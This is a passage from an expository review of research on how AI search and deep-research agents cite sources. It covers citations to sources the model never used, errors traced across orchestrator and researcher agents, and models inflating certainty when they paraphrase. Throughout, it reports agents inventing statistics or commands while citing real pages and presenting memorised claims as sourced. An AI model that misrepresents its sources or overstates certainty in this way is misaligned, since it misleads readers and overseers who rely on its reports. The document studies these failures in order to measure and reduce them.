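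Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest Fact Check score, 77%, but its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%. Claude Sonnet improved from 52% in version 4.5 to 59% in version 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also among the most recent models tested, scored 48% and 49%. All three companies have since released newer models, so these scores describe the systems of early 2026.

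Onweller and colleagues then varied how much two of the models could search by limiting their tool calls, such as searches and page visits. The table gives the Fact Check scores at five of the seven limits:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall from 2 calls to 150 was 42 percentage points. At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so the agents kept finding suitable pages but matched their sentences to them less and less well. The researchers suspect information overload, because models have to keep more sources apart. This is plausible, but agents that search more may also write more detailed sentences, which are harder to support. The test doesn't separate the two explanations.

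Some scoring rules are strict. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model never meant to cite. Fact Check also fails a sentence if the judge is uncertain. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. Because they scored finished reports, their results do not show which step or agent introduced an error.

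*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found the same kind of failure with a different method. It collected ten search models' answers to 11,200 questions from expert forums and used GPT-4o mini to score 761,495 citations on a five-point scale. GPT-4o mini's scores agreed well with those of human raters on a sample. About 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source badly enough to get one of the two lowest scores, and the rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. The study could not score citations whose pages were inaccessible.

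Low error rates per citation add up over a whole answer. Claude Sonnet misrepresented the source in 13.1% of its citations, but it gave about 13 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such error.

The study also shows why it isn't enough for a cited source to support the claim. Claude Haiku represented its sources most faithfully, but 30.1% of its citations were to types of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of the sources it cited. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while those from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs and misrepresented most of them.

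### Sources that the model did not use

Whether the model used the cited source matters a great deal for tracing where a claim came from. It may not matter if the doctor only wants to check the claim, because Paper Y is the same evidence either way.

Suppose a journal retracts paper Y, and a hospital removes it from its document collection and runs the system again. If a claim that cited Y came from the model's training data, it can reappear with a citation to another paper. Such claims can also cause the double counting that a provenance graph is meant to prevent. If three agents run on the same model and repeat a claim from the same newspaper article in its training data, but each cites a different paper, the graph will show three independent sources.

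Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model's citations report the sources it used. They took a short phrase from the model's answer, added it to a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, they took this as a sign that the model was matching words instead of reporting its source. With Command R+, a model built for RAG, up to 57% of citations moved.

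Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added control runs. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. When they added four words from the model's answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia and for 3% on a set of web pages. In the control runs, which had no planted words, the model never cited those passages for the same claims. The figures may be lower than 57% because the model and the scoring were different.

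Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent explanation. Once the words are planted, the passage does contain the claim's wording, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to cite the passages.

The best measurement so far avoids this problem by changing a fact in the passages the model reads. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) first had a model answer a question from five passages. If the answer and the passages both gave the year 1990, for example, they might change it to 2015 throughout the passages and ask again. An answer of 2015 must then have come from the passages, while an answer of 1990 must have come from memory, because the passages no longer contained that year. They discarded answers that gave neither.

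Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from the model's memory rather than the retrieved passages. The rate generally rose with size within the Qwen family, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation did not show where a claim came from.

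The rates depend on the size of the edit. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 13.3% to 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by only 2 to 5 years, and rose to 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that reads an absurd date may reject the passage and answer from memory, even though it would have used the unedited passage. An early version of the test left the original values in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates until the researchers fixed it. The method works by changing a number, so it cannot test a claim without one, such as "drug X lowers relapse". The results also don't show how high the rate is for today's largest models.

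Checking whether the cited passage supports a claim did not reveal which claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues ran this check with an NLI model and scored how well it distinguished those claims from claims based on the passage. It averaged 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They argue that such checks must fail because a model working from memory picks a source that agrees with it. That holds for ordinary passages, but the edited passages in their test contradicted the claims from memory, so a good checker should have noticed. The score therefore also shows that this NLI model missed changed numbers.

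Another approach is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores this separately from whether the answer and its citations are correct. Removing sources works poorly as a test when they overlap. If paper Y and a review article both report the trial, removing either one may change nothing, even if the model used both. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, methods that remove single passages did only slightly better than guessing. Their best detector compared the model's predictions with and without the passages and averaged 0.79, but more than half of its warnings would have been false alarms.

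*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests why a model's citations can change with little effect on its answers. Van Dort and Heuss copied internal activity in Llama 3.1 8B between runs with relevant and irrelevant documents to find which parts controlled citing. Strengthening those parts by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. The decision to cite depended heavily on matching names, such as "Uganda" in both the question and the document. The experiment covered one small model and mostly simple questions, so larger models may work differently.

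Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5 7B with rewards for correct answers. None followed the planted words measurably less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often on one dataset. The rewards did not depend on whether the model cited the passage it had used. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words, but have not yet tried it.

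## Where do citations go wrong in a chain of agents?

Scores for finished reports do not show which agent made a mistake. Developers need to know this because a better model for the first agent won't help much if the citations disappear two handoffs later.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced such mistakes through three open-source deep research systems: NVIDIA's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026, they ranked highest among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions with a public leaderboard.

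### How the three systems pass material along

All three systems have searchers, researchers and an orchestrator. A searcher can condense the pages that a search engine finds into snippets, which are passages copied word for word from one page, or into a summary in new words. A researcher turns this material into notes, and the orchestrator writes the report from them.

NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* describes the sequence of steps in AI-Q. The orchestrator first sends the question to a planner, which runs some searches and returns an outline with four to six search queries. By default, two rounds of research follow. After each round, the orchestrator updates its draft and looks for gaps. Finally, it numbers the citations and writes the finished report. Anthropic's research system splits this last job by giving the citations to a separate agent.

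Ordinary software then compares each cited address in AI-Q's report with a log of the pages that the search tools returned, and deletes any citation without a match. This removes invented addresses but doesn't test whether a page supports the sentence that cites it.

MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report one chapter at a time before the orchestrator edits it. The agents cite their internal notes by codes such as "[Note: 02e74b]", and the orchestrator is supposed to replace these with web addresses. It sometimes fails to do so, which leaves the reader with a code they can't trace to a source.

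The systems also use different models. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as its researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 for the orchestrator, GPT-5 mini for the reporter and researcher, and GPT-5 nano for the searcher. TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for everything.

### Judging each agent by its own inputs

Citation recall normally checks a sentence in the report against the original sources. Hirsch and colleagues instead checked each agent's output only against the input that agent had received, which they assumed was correct. An agent that accurately repeats a false statement and its citation therefore passes. The judge model (here GPT-5 mini) also has to read only a few notes instead of hundreds of web pages.

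One sentence from an AI-Q report shows how the test works. The orchestrator wrote that in 1992 the investment company Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings, whatever their price relative to their intrinsic value. It gave no citation. One of the researcher's notes contained almost the same sentence, with a link to the company's 1992 letter to shareholders. The judge goes through up to four tests:

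1. It copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages together don't fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*. The researcher's note does support the Berkshire sentence, so the test continues.
2. It sets aside any passages without a citation and checks the support again. If the remaining passages are not enough, the error is *uncited input reliance*. The note has a link, so the sentence passes.
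3. It looks for the sentence's own citations, including any nearby that clearly apply to it. If there are none, the error is an *uncited output*. The Berkshire sentence fails here.
4. If the sentence does have citations, the judge keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence also cites, and checks the support once more. A failure at this point means *insufficient citations*. The Berkshire sentence would have received this label if the orchestrator had cited only the 1993 letter.

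The judge stops at the first failure, so a sentence gets only one label even if several things are wrong with it. The "hallucination" label also doesn't always mean that the model made something up. In another AI-Q report, a sentence about Japanese consumers and food safety included points that weren't in the orchestrator's inputs, but the cited article did discuss some of them. The model may have known the article from its training.

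Snippets get a simpler test because each comes from a single page. The judge checks whether the full page supports the snippet, since a passage can mislead when a searcher takes it out of context.

### One document or several

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. They discarded sentences that needed no citation and sampled snippets whole. This left between 110 and 200 items for each agent. The table shows the share with an error:

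| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | none | none |
| Reporter | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Only the searchers that handle one page at a time had low error rates. In AI-Q, 3.8% of single-page snippets had an error, compared with 62.0% of sentences in the summaries, each of which draws on up to three pages.

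This comparison exaggerates the effect of adding documents, because a copied passage can go wrong in fewer ways than a rewritten one. Comparing summaries with summaries is fairer. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise one page at a time, and their error rates were 0.9% and 14.9%. But different models wrote these summaries. AI-Q gets its summaries from Tavily, a commercial search service, while MS-Agent passes short pages on without summarising them. Nobody has yet run the same model on one page and then on three within these systems.

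Several documents are probably harder to cite correctly, though, because an agent that combines them has to keep track of which fact came from which page. It can cite one document for a fact that came from another, which can't happen when it has only one. For example, AI-Q's researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The press release gave the $1 billion, but the percentage came from other documents that the researcher didn't cite.

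Older research supports this. In *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024), five language models summarised sets of news articles and conversations. On average, up to 75% of the content in the summaries was hallucinated, with more of it towards the end. Today's models are much stronger, so the figure itself is out of date.

The kind of error also changes along the chain. Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of those by its orchestrator. In MS-Agent, they fell from 92% for the researcher to 78% for the reporter and 0% for the orchestrator. The later agents in both systems run on stronger models, which probably explains much of the shift. In TrajectoryKit, which uses the same small model throughout, most errors at every stage were hallucinations. Separating the effect of the model from that of the role would require running AI-Q with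 the same model in every role.

### Why the orchestrator causes most errors in the report

In the second half of the study, Hirsch and colleagues started from the finished reports. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each sentence that failed, they applied the four tests to the agent that wrote the report. If they found an error, they attributed it to that agent and stopped. Otherwise, they moved back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage and repeated the tests.

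In AI-Q, this procedure attributed 84.7% of the report's errors to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researcher and 0.4% to the searcher's summaries. The table instead gives the share of each agent's own sentences that contain an error. The researcher can therefore have a higher error rate in the table (70.8%, against 30.9% for the orchestrator) and still account for fewer of the report's errors.

Many of the researcher's errors never reach the report because the orchestrator doesn't use every note. Others may reach the report but no longer count as errors there. If the researcher makes a claim that the full page supports but its snippets don't, the claim fails the test against the researcher's inputs. The report's sentence can still pass because citation recall compares it with the full page.

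The order of the search also affects which mistakes it finds. Suppose the researcher invents a figure and attaches a citation to it, and the orchestrator copies the figure without the citation. Both agents have made a mistake, but the search stops at the orchestrator and never reaches the researcher.

The drug X example has the same problem. A strict judge would label the writer's unhedged sentence a hallucination and stop there. If the writer had kept every hedge, the judge would still blame it for uncited input reliance, because the method expects agents to leave out anything that arrives without a source. In both cases, the judge would not blame the summariser, which cut the citation.

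The 84.7% therefore measures how often the orchestrator made a mistake of its own. Some of the sentences with those mistakes may also rest on a bad note, so they could still be wrong even if the orchestrator were perfect.

The types of error give a rough idea of how many of the orchestrator's errors were its own fault. About 48% were uncited outputs, like the Berkshire sentence, where the orchestrator received a citation and dropped it. Another 30% were hallucinations. Uncited input reliance, where an earlier agent may have lost the source, accounts for at most the remaining 22%, which also includes insufficient citations.

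Some errors do pass all the way from the searcher to the reader. In one case, a search summary claimed that a new office of the US Space Force would share its tracking data through joint databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim and cited the URLs that came with the summary. The orchestrator condensed the researcher's note correctly and kept the citations. The researcher and orchestrator both passed their own tests, but the reader saw an invented claim with links to real articles.

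Rewriting can also make an invented claim harder to recognise. AI-Q's researcher made up a procedure for scheduling the resizing of a computer cluster, including commands that don't exist, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a general statement that such scheduling was possible. An engineer who tried the commands would have seen them fail, but the general statement contains no commands to test.

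The other two systems went wrong in different ways. In MS-Agent, the tracing attributed 52.6% of the errors to the orchestrator and 47.4% to the reporter. Nearly all of the orchestrator's errors involved citations. In TrajectoryKit, the tracing attributed every error to the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. The orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and cited a real source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so that measure is poor at detecting invented statistics.

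### Do errors start early or late?

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found that harmful errors were more common late in the process. They collected 2,790 runs from two other research systems, each with three different models, and divided every run into steps such as searching, deciding between candidates and writing the answer. Human experts marked the harmful errors with help from language models. They found errors in 2.9% of search steps, 60.5% of decision steps and 51.8% of final writing steps.

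Those late rates include inherited errors, because the experts also marked any step that relied on an earlier mistake. In one run, an agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues. It settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking all the clues. Later it used the winner's career to satisfy a clue about the loser, and it based its final answer on the same match. The experts marked four steps as errors, all of which followed from that premature choice.

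*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traced each error to the earlier ones it depended on, to find where such chains begin. In Google's and OpenAI's research agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. This doesn't contradict the result for AI-Q, because Zhan and colleagues located the first error in a chain, while Hirsch and colleagues stopped at the last agent to make one. Early errors also have more time to cause others.

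Zhan and colleagues distinguished claims that no retrieved document supports from claims that cite the wrong document. OpenAI's agent made up 14.6% of its claims and misattributed 7.5%. An open-source agent from Salesforce made up fewer (10.6%) but misattributed more (21.4%), so an agent that makes up fewer claims doesn't necessarily cite better. The researchers chose their 100 questions to provoke errors, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower.

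Automatic methods still have trouble finding the first error in a chain. Wang, Feng and colleagues tested several models and auditing methods on 1,000 of their annotated runs, and the best combination correctly identified the first error in only 24.1% of them. In the snooker case, most of the simpler methods detected the confusion between winner and loser but missed the choice that had led to it.

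### How far to trust the judge

The method of Hirsch and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty by comparing one agent at a time with its own inputs, but it still depends on a model's judgement. To check that judgement, two people independently labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled any disagreement. The model chose the same label as the humans in 76% of cases.

An error rate of 24% could not by itself explain the gap between 3.8% and 70.8%. It could easily change smaller differences, such as the balance between hallucinations and insufficient citations. Some cases are also hard for people. The two annotators' agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

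The annotators saw only sentences from final reports, so they checked only the judge's verdicts on the orchestrator. Nobody checked its verdicts on the researcher's notes or the search summaries, which had the highest error rates in AI-Q. The tracing also relies on the judge to find the right supporting passages, because those passages determine which agent to examine next. The judge and the annotators picked the same passages for 75% of the relevant sentences.

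The small number of questions adds to the uncertainty. Ten sentences from one report share a topic and many of their sources, so 200 sentences from 20 reports are less informative than 200 from separate reports. All 20 questions were in English, and the study left out tables, where many reports put their numbers.

The results also cover only one version of AI-Q. In the newer design described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, a separate writer agent normally produces the final text, and developers can turn off the software that checks citations. Errors that Hirsch and colleagues attributed to the orchestrator might now come from the writer agent.

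### Two changes to AI-Q

Based on their results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q. The first added the sentence "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's instructions. The second removed the researcher's notes from the orchestrator's input and left only the raw snippets from the pages the notes cited. The orchestrator already received these snippets at the end of each note, so the second change gave it less to read and no new evidence.

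They tested each change separately on 50 questions. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which indicate how much a score might vary by chance:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |
| With snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |

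Both changes raised recall by about 5 percentage points. Precision rose by 3.4 points with the instruction and 6.5 with the snippets, while report quality hardly changed. The snippets probably helped precision more because each one comes from a single page, which leaves little doubt about what to cite.

The evidence for these gains is weaker than it may look in the table. If the runs were independent, the standard error of each difference in recall would be between 5 and 6 points, about as large as the gain. The gain in precision from snippets is more convincing, at nearly twice its standard error. All versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could give a clearer result, but the study reports standard errors only for the separate scores. Both changes take so little work that developers could reasonably try them anyway.

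Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors that remained after they added the instruction. The orchestrator's share fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The researcher's share would have risen even if its work had not got worse, because the orchestrator made fewer errors. The search may also have reached some bad notes that the orchestrator's mistakes had previously hidden.

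Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. Uncited input reliance and insufficient citations together must therefore have grown from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator probably began to cite sources for sentences it would previously have left uncited, but often chose sources that didn't fully support them. Those errors are harder to notice than missing citations because the reader has to open the source to find them.

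## Why do hedges disappear when a claim is restated?

An agent may drop a claim's hedges even if it keeps the citation. People also drop hedges when they repeat what they have heard. Experiments on people explain the loss better than experiments on models, because researchers can ask people afterwards what they remembered and what they considered important.

### Voice messages about house prices

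*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In the main experiment, 540 people listened to recorded forecasts about house prices in an American city and a retailer's revenue, then passed on each forecast in a voice message. Another 1,510 people heard either the original recordings or the voice messages.

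The three economists varied the level of each forecast (whether it predicted a rise or a fall) and its reliability. A reliable speaker might say "definitely" and cite respectable evidence, while an unreliable one might say "possibly", hesitate and admit to having no expertise. Senders could win $20 if their message changed listeners' beliefs about as much as the original did, so they had a financial incentive to convey both level and reliability.

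Listeners then estimated what the original speaker had predicted and how reliable the prediction was. After one retelling, the difference between their estimates for high and low forecasts was 34% smaller than among listeners who heard the originals, but the difference between their reliability ratings for reliable and unreliable forecasts was 91% smaller.

After the retelling, unreliable forecasts seemed more reliable and reliable ones seemed less so. The senders had left out whatever marked a forecast as weak or strong, rather than exaggerating in general, so listeners assumed its reliability was middling.

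Lack of space doesn't explain why hedges disappear. The messages were on average half as long as the originals, but even the longest tenth, which were about the same length, mentioned reliability less than 30% of the time. Senders who spoke for longer mostly gave more of the arguments for the forecast. Stating the speaker's confidence as a percentage didn't help much, since 89% of the difference in reliability still disappeared.

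### Why the senders left reliability out

The senders lost information about reliability even though they seemed to think it mattered. When Graeber and colleagues asked them how much each kind of information would improve their chance of a bonus, they answered 71% for level and 68% for reliability on average. In a further experiment, some senders were told explicitly that their bonus depended equally on both, and the loss was still 65% for reliability, compared with 40% for level.

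Reliability might instead be harder to put into words. To test this, the researchers let 97 new participants choose whether level or reliability would determine their bonus. About 62% chose reliability, and participants rated it slightly easier to convey than level. Nearly everyone passed on the kind of information they had chosen.

The senders hadn't forgotten the original's reliability either. After recording their messages, they could still judge it about as well as people who had just heard the original. The remaining explanation was that they didn't think of reliability while speaking.

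The last experiment tested this with reminders. Just before each recording, senders had to tick both level and reliability as things they needed to convey, and large red text on the recording screen repeated this. Nearly 80% of the messages now mentioned reliability, up from 30–40%. The loss of reliability fell to 39%, below the loss of level, which had risen to 53%. The reminders removed the gap, but much of both kinds of information was still lost. Talking about reliability may have left less room for the forecast itself.

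People may need the reminder because they are rarely asked about reliability in everyday conversation. Graeber and colleagues used a language model to find 70,974 questions in recorded British conversations, and only 102 were explicitly about how certain or reliable the answer was. Expressions of reliability are also more alike than claims are. "Maybe" can apply to any subject, so it is probably harder to recall than a specific argument about building permits.

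The doctor's question, whether any drug lowers the relapse rate, is also only about the level. An orchestrator that forwards it unchanged gives its subagents no cue to report how strong the evidence is. The part about memory applies less well to models, because the summariser has the reader's full sentence in its context window while it writes.

### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

Editors sometimes remove hedges on purpose. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies completed a classified joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, called a National Intelligence Estimate. The CIA released a public version, known as the white paper, a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) found that the white paper dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. The white paper also left out several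 agencies' dissenting views and a box that rated the agencies' confidence in the main judgments.

The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* printed some of the passages side by side:

| Classified estimate | White paper | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | The hedge has gone |
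| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin", and other agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including mustard", and others | The hedge now covers only which agents Iraq was making |
| "Although we have little specific information", Saddam "probably has stocked at least 100 metric tons" | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" | The hedge remains, but the warning about thin evidence has gone |

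Software that merely counted hedges would have missed the last two changes, because "probably" appears in both white paper sentences.

Officials told the Senate committee that investigated the estimate that they had cut "we" from the white paper "purely for stylistic reasons", because the paper would represent the whole government. The committee's staff never fully established how the two versions came to differ, so this explanation may be incomplete. Still, a hedge could plausibly disappear this way, because an editor who deletes "we judge" to avoid the pronoun also deletes the uncertainty.

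Some caveats had disappeared one step earlier. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), several analysts complain that the key judgments at the front of the classified estimate were worded less carefully than the text behind them. The key judgments stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. A CIA analyst said that adding "we assess that" would have been more accurate. A State Department analyst pointed out that many people read only the key judgments.

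In the economists' experiments, retelling pulled weak and strong claims towards the middle. The changes to the Iraq estimate mostly made it sound more certain and more alarming, although the Carnegie Endowment also lists a few omissions that had the opposite effect. Keeping every hedge would not have made the estimate right. Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

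### How to measure certainty distortion

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured the same kind of loss in language models. They call it certainty distortion, a change in how certain a text sounds after a model has rewritten it with instructions to keep its meaning. If c is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, then the difference for one rewrite and the distortion rate for a whole set are:

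```
δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

distortion rate = rewrites with δ ≠ 0 / all rewrites
```

δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain than the source and negative when it sounds less certain. For example, if the summariser's "suggests that drug X may lower relapse" had a certainty of 0.4 and the writer's "lowers relapse" had 0.9, δ would be 0.5.

Scoring each text separately proved too coarse. Existing classifiers gave "suggested the importance of" nearly the same score as "strongly support the importance of". Belem and colleagues therefore had a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. They labeled the texts "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which was the original, and the model chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair twice, once in each order. If the two answers favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

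To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs of science texts, with each person rating 20 pairs. They often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's correlation with the average human rating was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore at least as good as one person at a task that people find hard. The annotators saw no radiology texts, so this check doesn't cover the medical results.

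The judge also reports some differences that don't exist. In an early trial with a simpler set of answers, it compared 100 pairs that models had written to be equally certain. It reported a shift in 13 pairs and a tie in 62, and gave contradictory answers for the other 25. A measured rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of rewrites would mislead a reader.

### How often models change the certainty

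The science texts were 397 single-sentence findings from research papers. Five models paraphrased each one and also rewrote it as if for the *New York Times*. The medical texts were 800 sentences from reports on chest X-rays, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. The models paraphrased these and also simplified them for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed, and how many increases there were for every decrease:

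| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
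| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were about even on the science texts, and Llama lowered certainty more often in radiology. Llama's radiology result may depend on the judge. When Belem and colleagues repeated the measurement with an older classifier, its paraphrases became more certain in 11.8% of cases and less certain in 1.2%.

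Models also shift claims somewhat towards the middle of the certainty range, as people do. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the most hedged science findings, and models lowered the certainty of 20–50% of the most confident ones. But the upward shift was stronger, and Claude Haiku and Gemini raised the certainty of about 20% of findings that already sounded confident. In one case, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

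Most of these shifts were slight. Counting only the judge's "clearly" verdicts lowers the rate for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%, though four of the five models still made more upward than downward shifts. The stricter figure is probably closer to how often a reader who saw both versions would notice the difference, but a reader of the final answer sees only one.

Summarisers work on more than one sentence, so Belem and colleagues also tested whole abstracts, which the models either paraphrased or summarised in one sentence. Certainty changed in 15–25% of the claims, depending on the model, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. This test is the closest to the drug X example and showed the strongest upward bias, but nobody has yet checked the judge's verdicts on these longer texts against human ratings.

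### Larger models

Belem and colleagues repeated news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing with larger models. They report the total rate and the increases, and the decreases below are the difference between the two (all in percent):

| Model | News, more certain | News, less certain | Radiology, more certain | Radiology, less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
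| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

In the Claude family, the larger models distorted news less often, almost entirely because they raised its certainty less often. GPT-5.4 distorted news about as often as its smallest sibling but erred in the other direction, making news less certain twice as often as more certain. In radiology, however, it mostly raised certainty. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that a model always overstates, or that a larger one will overstate less. Some of the larger models are also newer versions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

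### Five rewrites in a row

Agents in a chain may rewrite a claim several times. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

In science, most of the distortion happened in the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. In radiology, the share of sentences that had become more certain kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The share that had become less certain hardly changed for any model. One radiology sentence went from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to "may be present" and then to "are present".

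After five paraphrases, 40% of the sentences had been inflated. This corresponds to 20% in the first paraphrase and about 7% of the remaining intact sentences in each later one, ignoring any that changed back. If every paraphrase had inflated 20% of the intact sentences, the total would have been 67%. The first paraphrase therefore inflated the most sentences in both fields, but in radiology the later ones together inflated as many again.

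The radiology texts had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the science texts (4.84 against 1.54), so they had more hedges left to weaken after the first step. Belem and colleagues offer this as one possible reason, but the two fields differ in many other ways. Inflated radiology sentences also rarely became cautious again, since the text "are present" gives a model no sign that an earlier version said "could".

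The distortion rate levelled off in science, but it can stay flat while distorted sentences get worse, because it counts slight and clear shifts alike. In both fields, the judge's scores moved further towards "more certain" between the first and fifth versions. The test also used the same model and task at every step, so the rate might not level off in a real chain that paraphrases, then summarises, then answers a question.

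### What might cause it in models

Hedges take up space, but that explains only part of why they disappear. Shorter rewrites inflated certainty more often, but even among news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models made about half of them more certain. The long voice messages that left out reliability also suggest that space is not the only cause.

Genre conventions probably contribute. Science journalists often drop hedges, and models have read a great deal of science journalism. Asked to write for a newspaper, Claude Haiku turned "These studies provide evidence that" into "Scientists have discovered that". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the source's wording and distorted less. But when Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to news texts people had written about the same findings, the distortion rate was only 23.9%, compared with 44–75% for the models. The journalists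 had different instructions and may have had more information, so the comparison isn't fair. Genre also can't explain the distortion in plain paraphrases.

Post-training, in which developers adjust a model to give answers people prefer, may also cause hedges to disappear. Earlier research on question answering found that models began to favour confident wording after such training, and that the people whose ratings guided it penalised expressions of doubt. It is unknown whether this carries over to rewriting. A direct test would have a model rewrite the same sentences before and after post-training.

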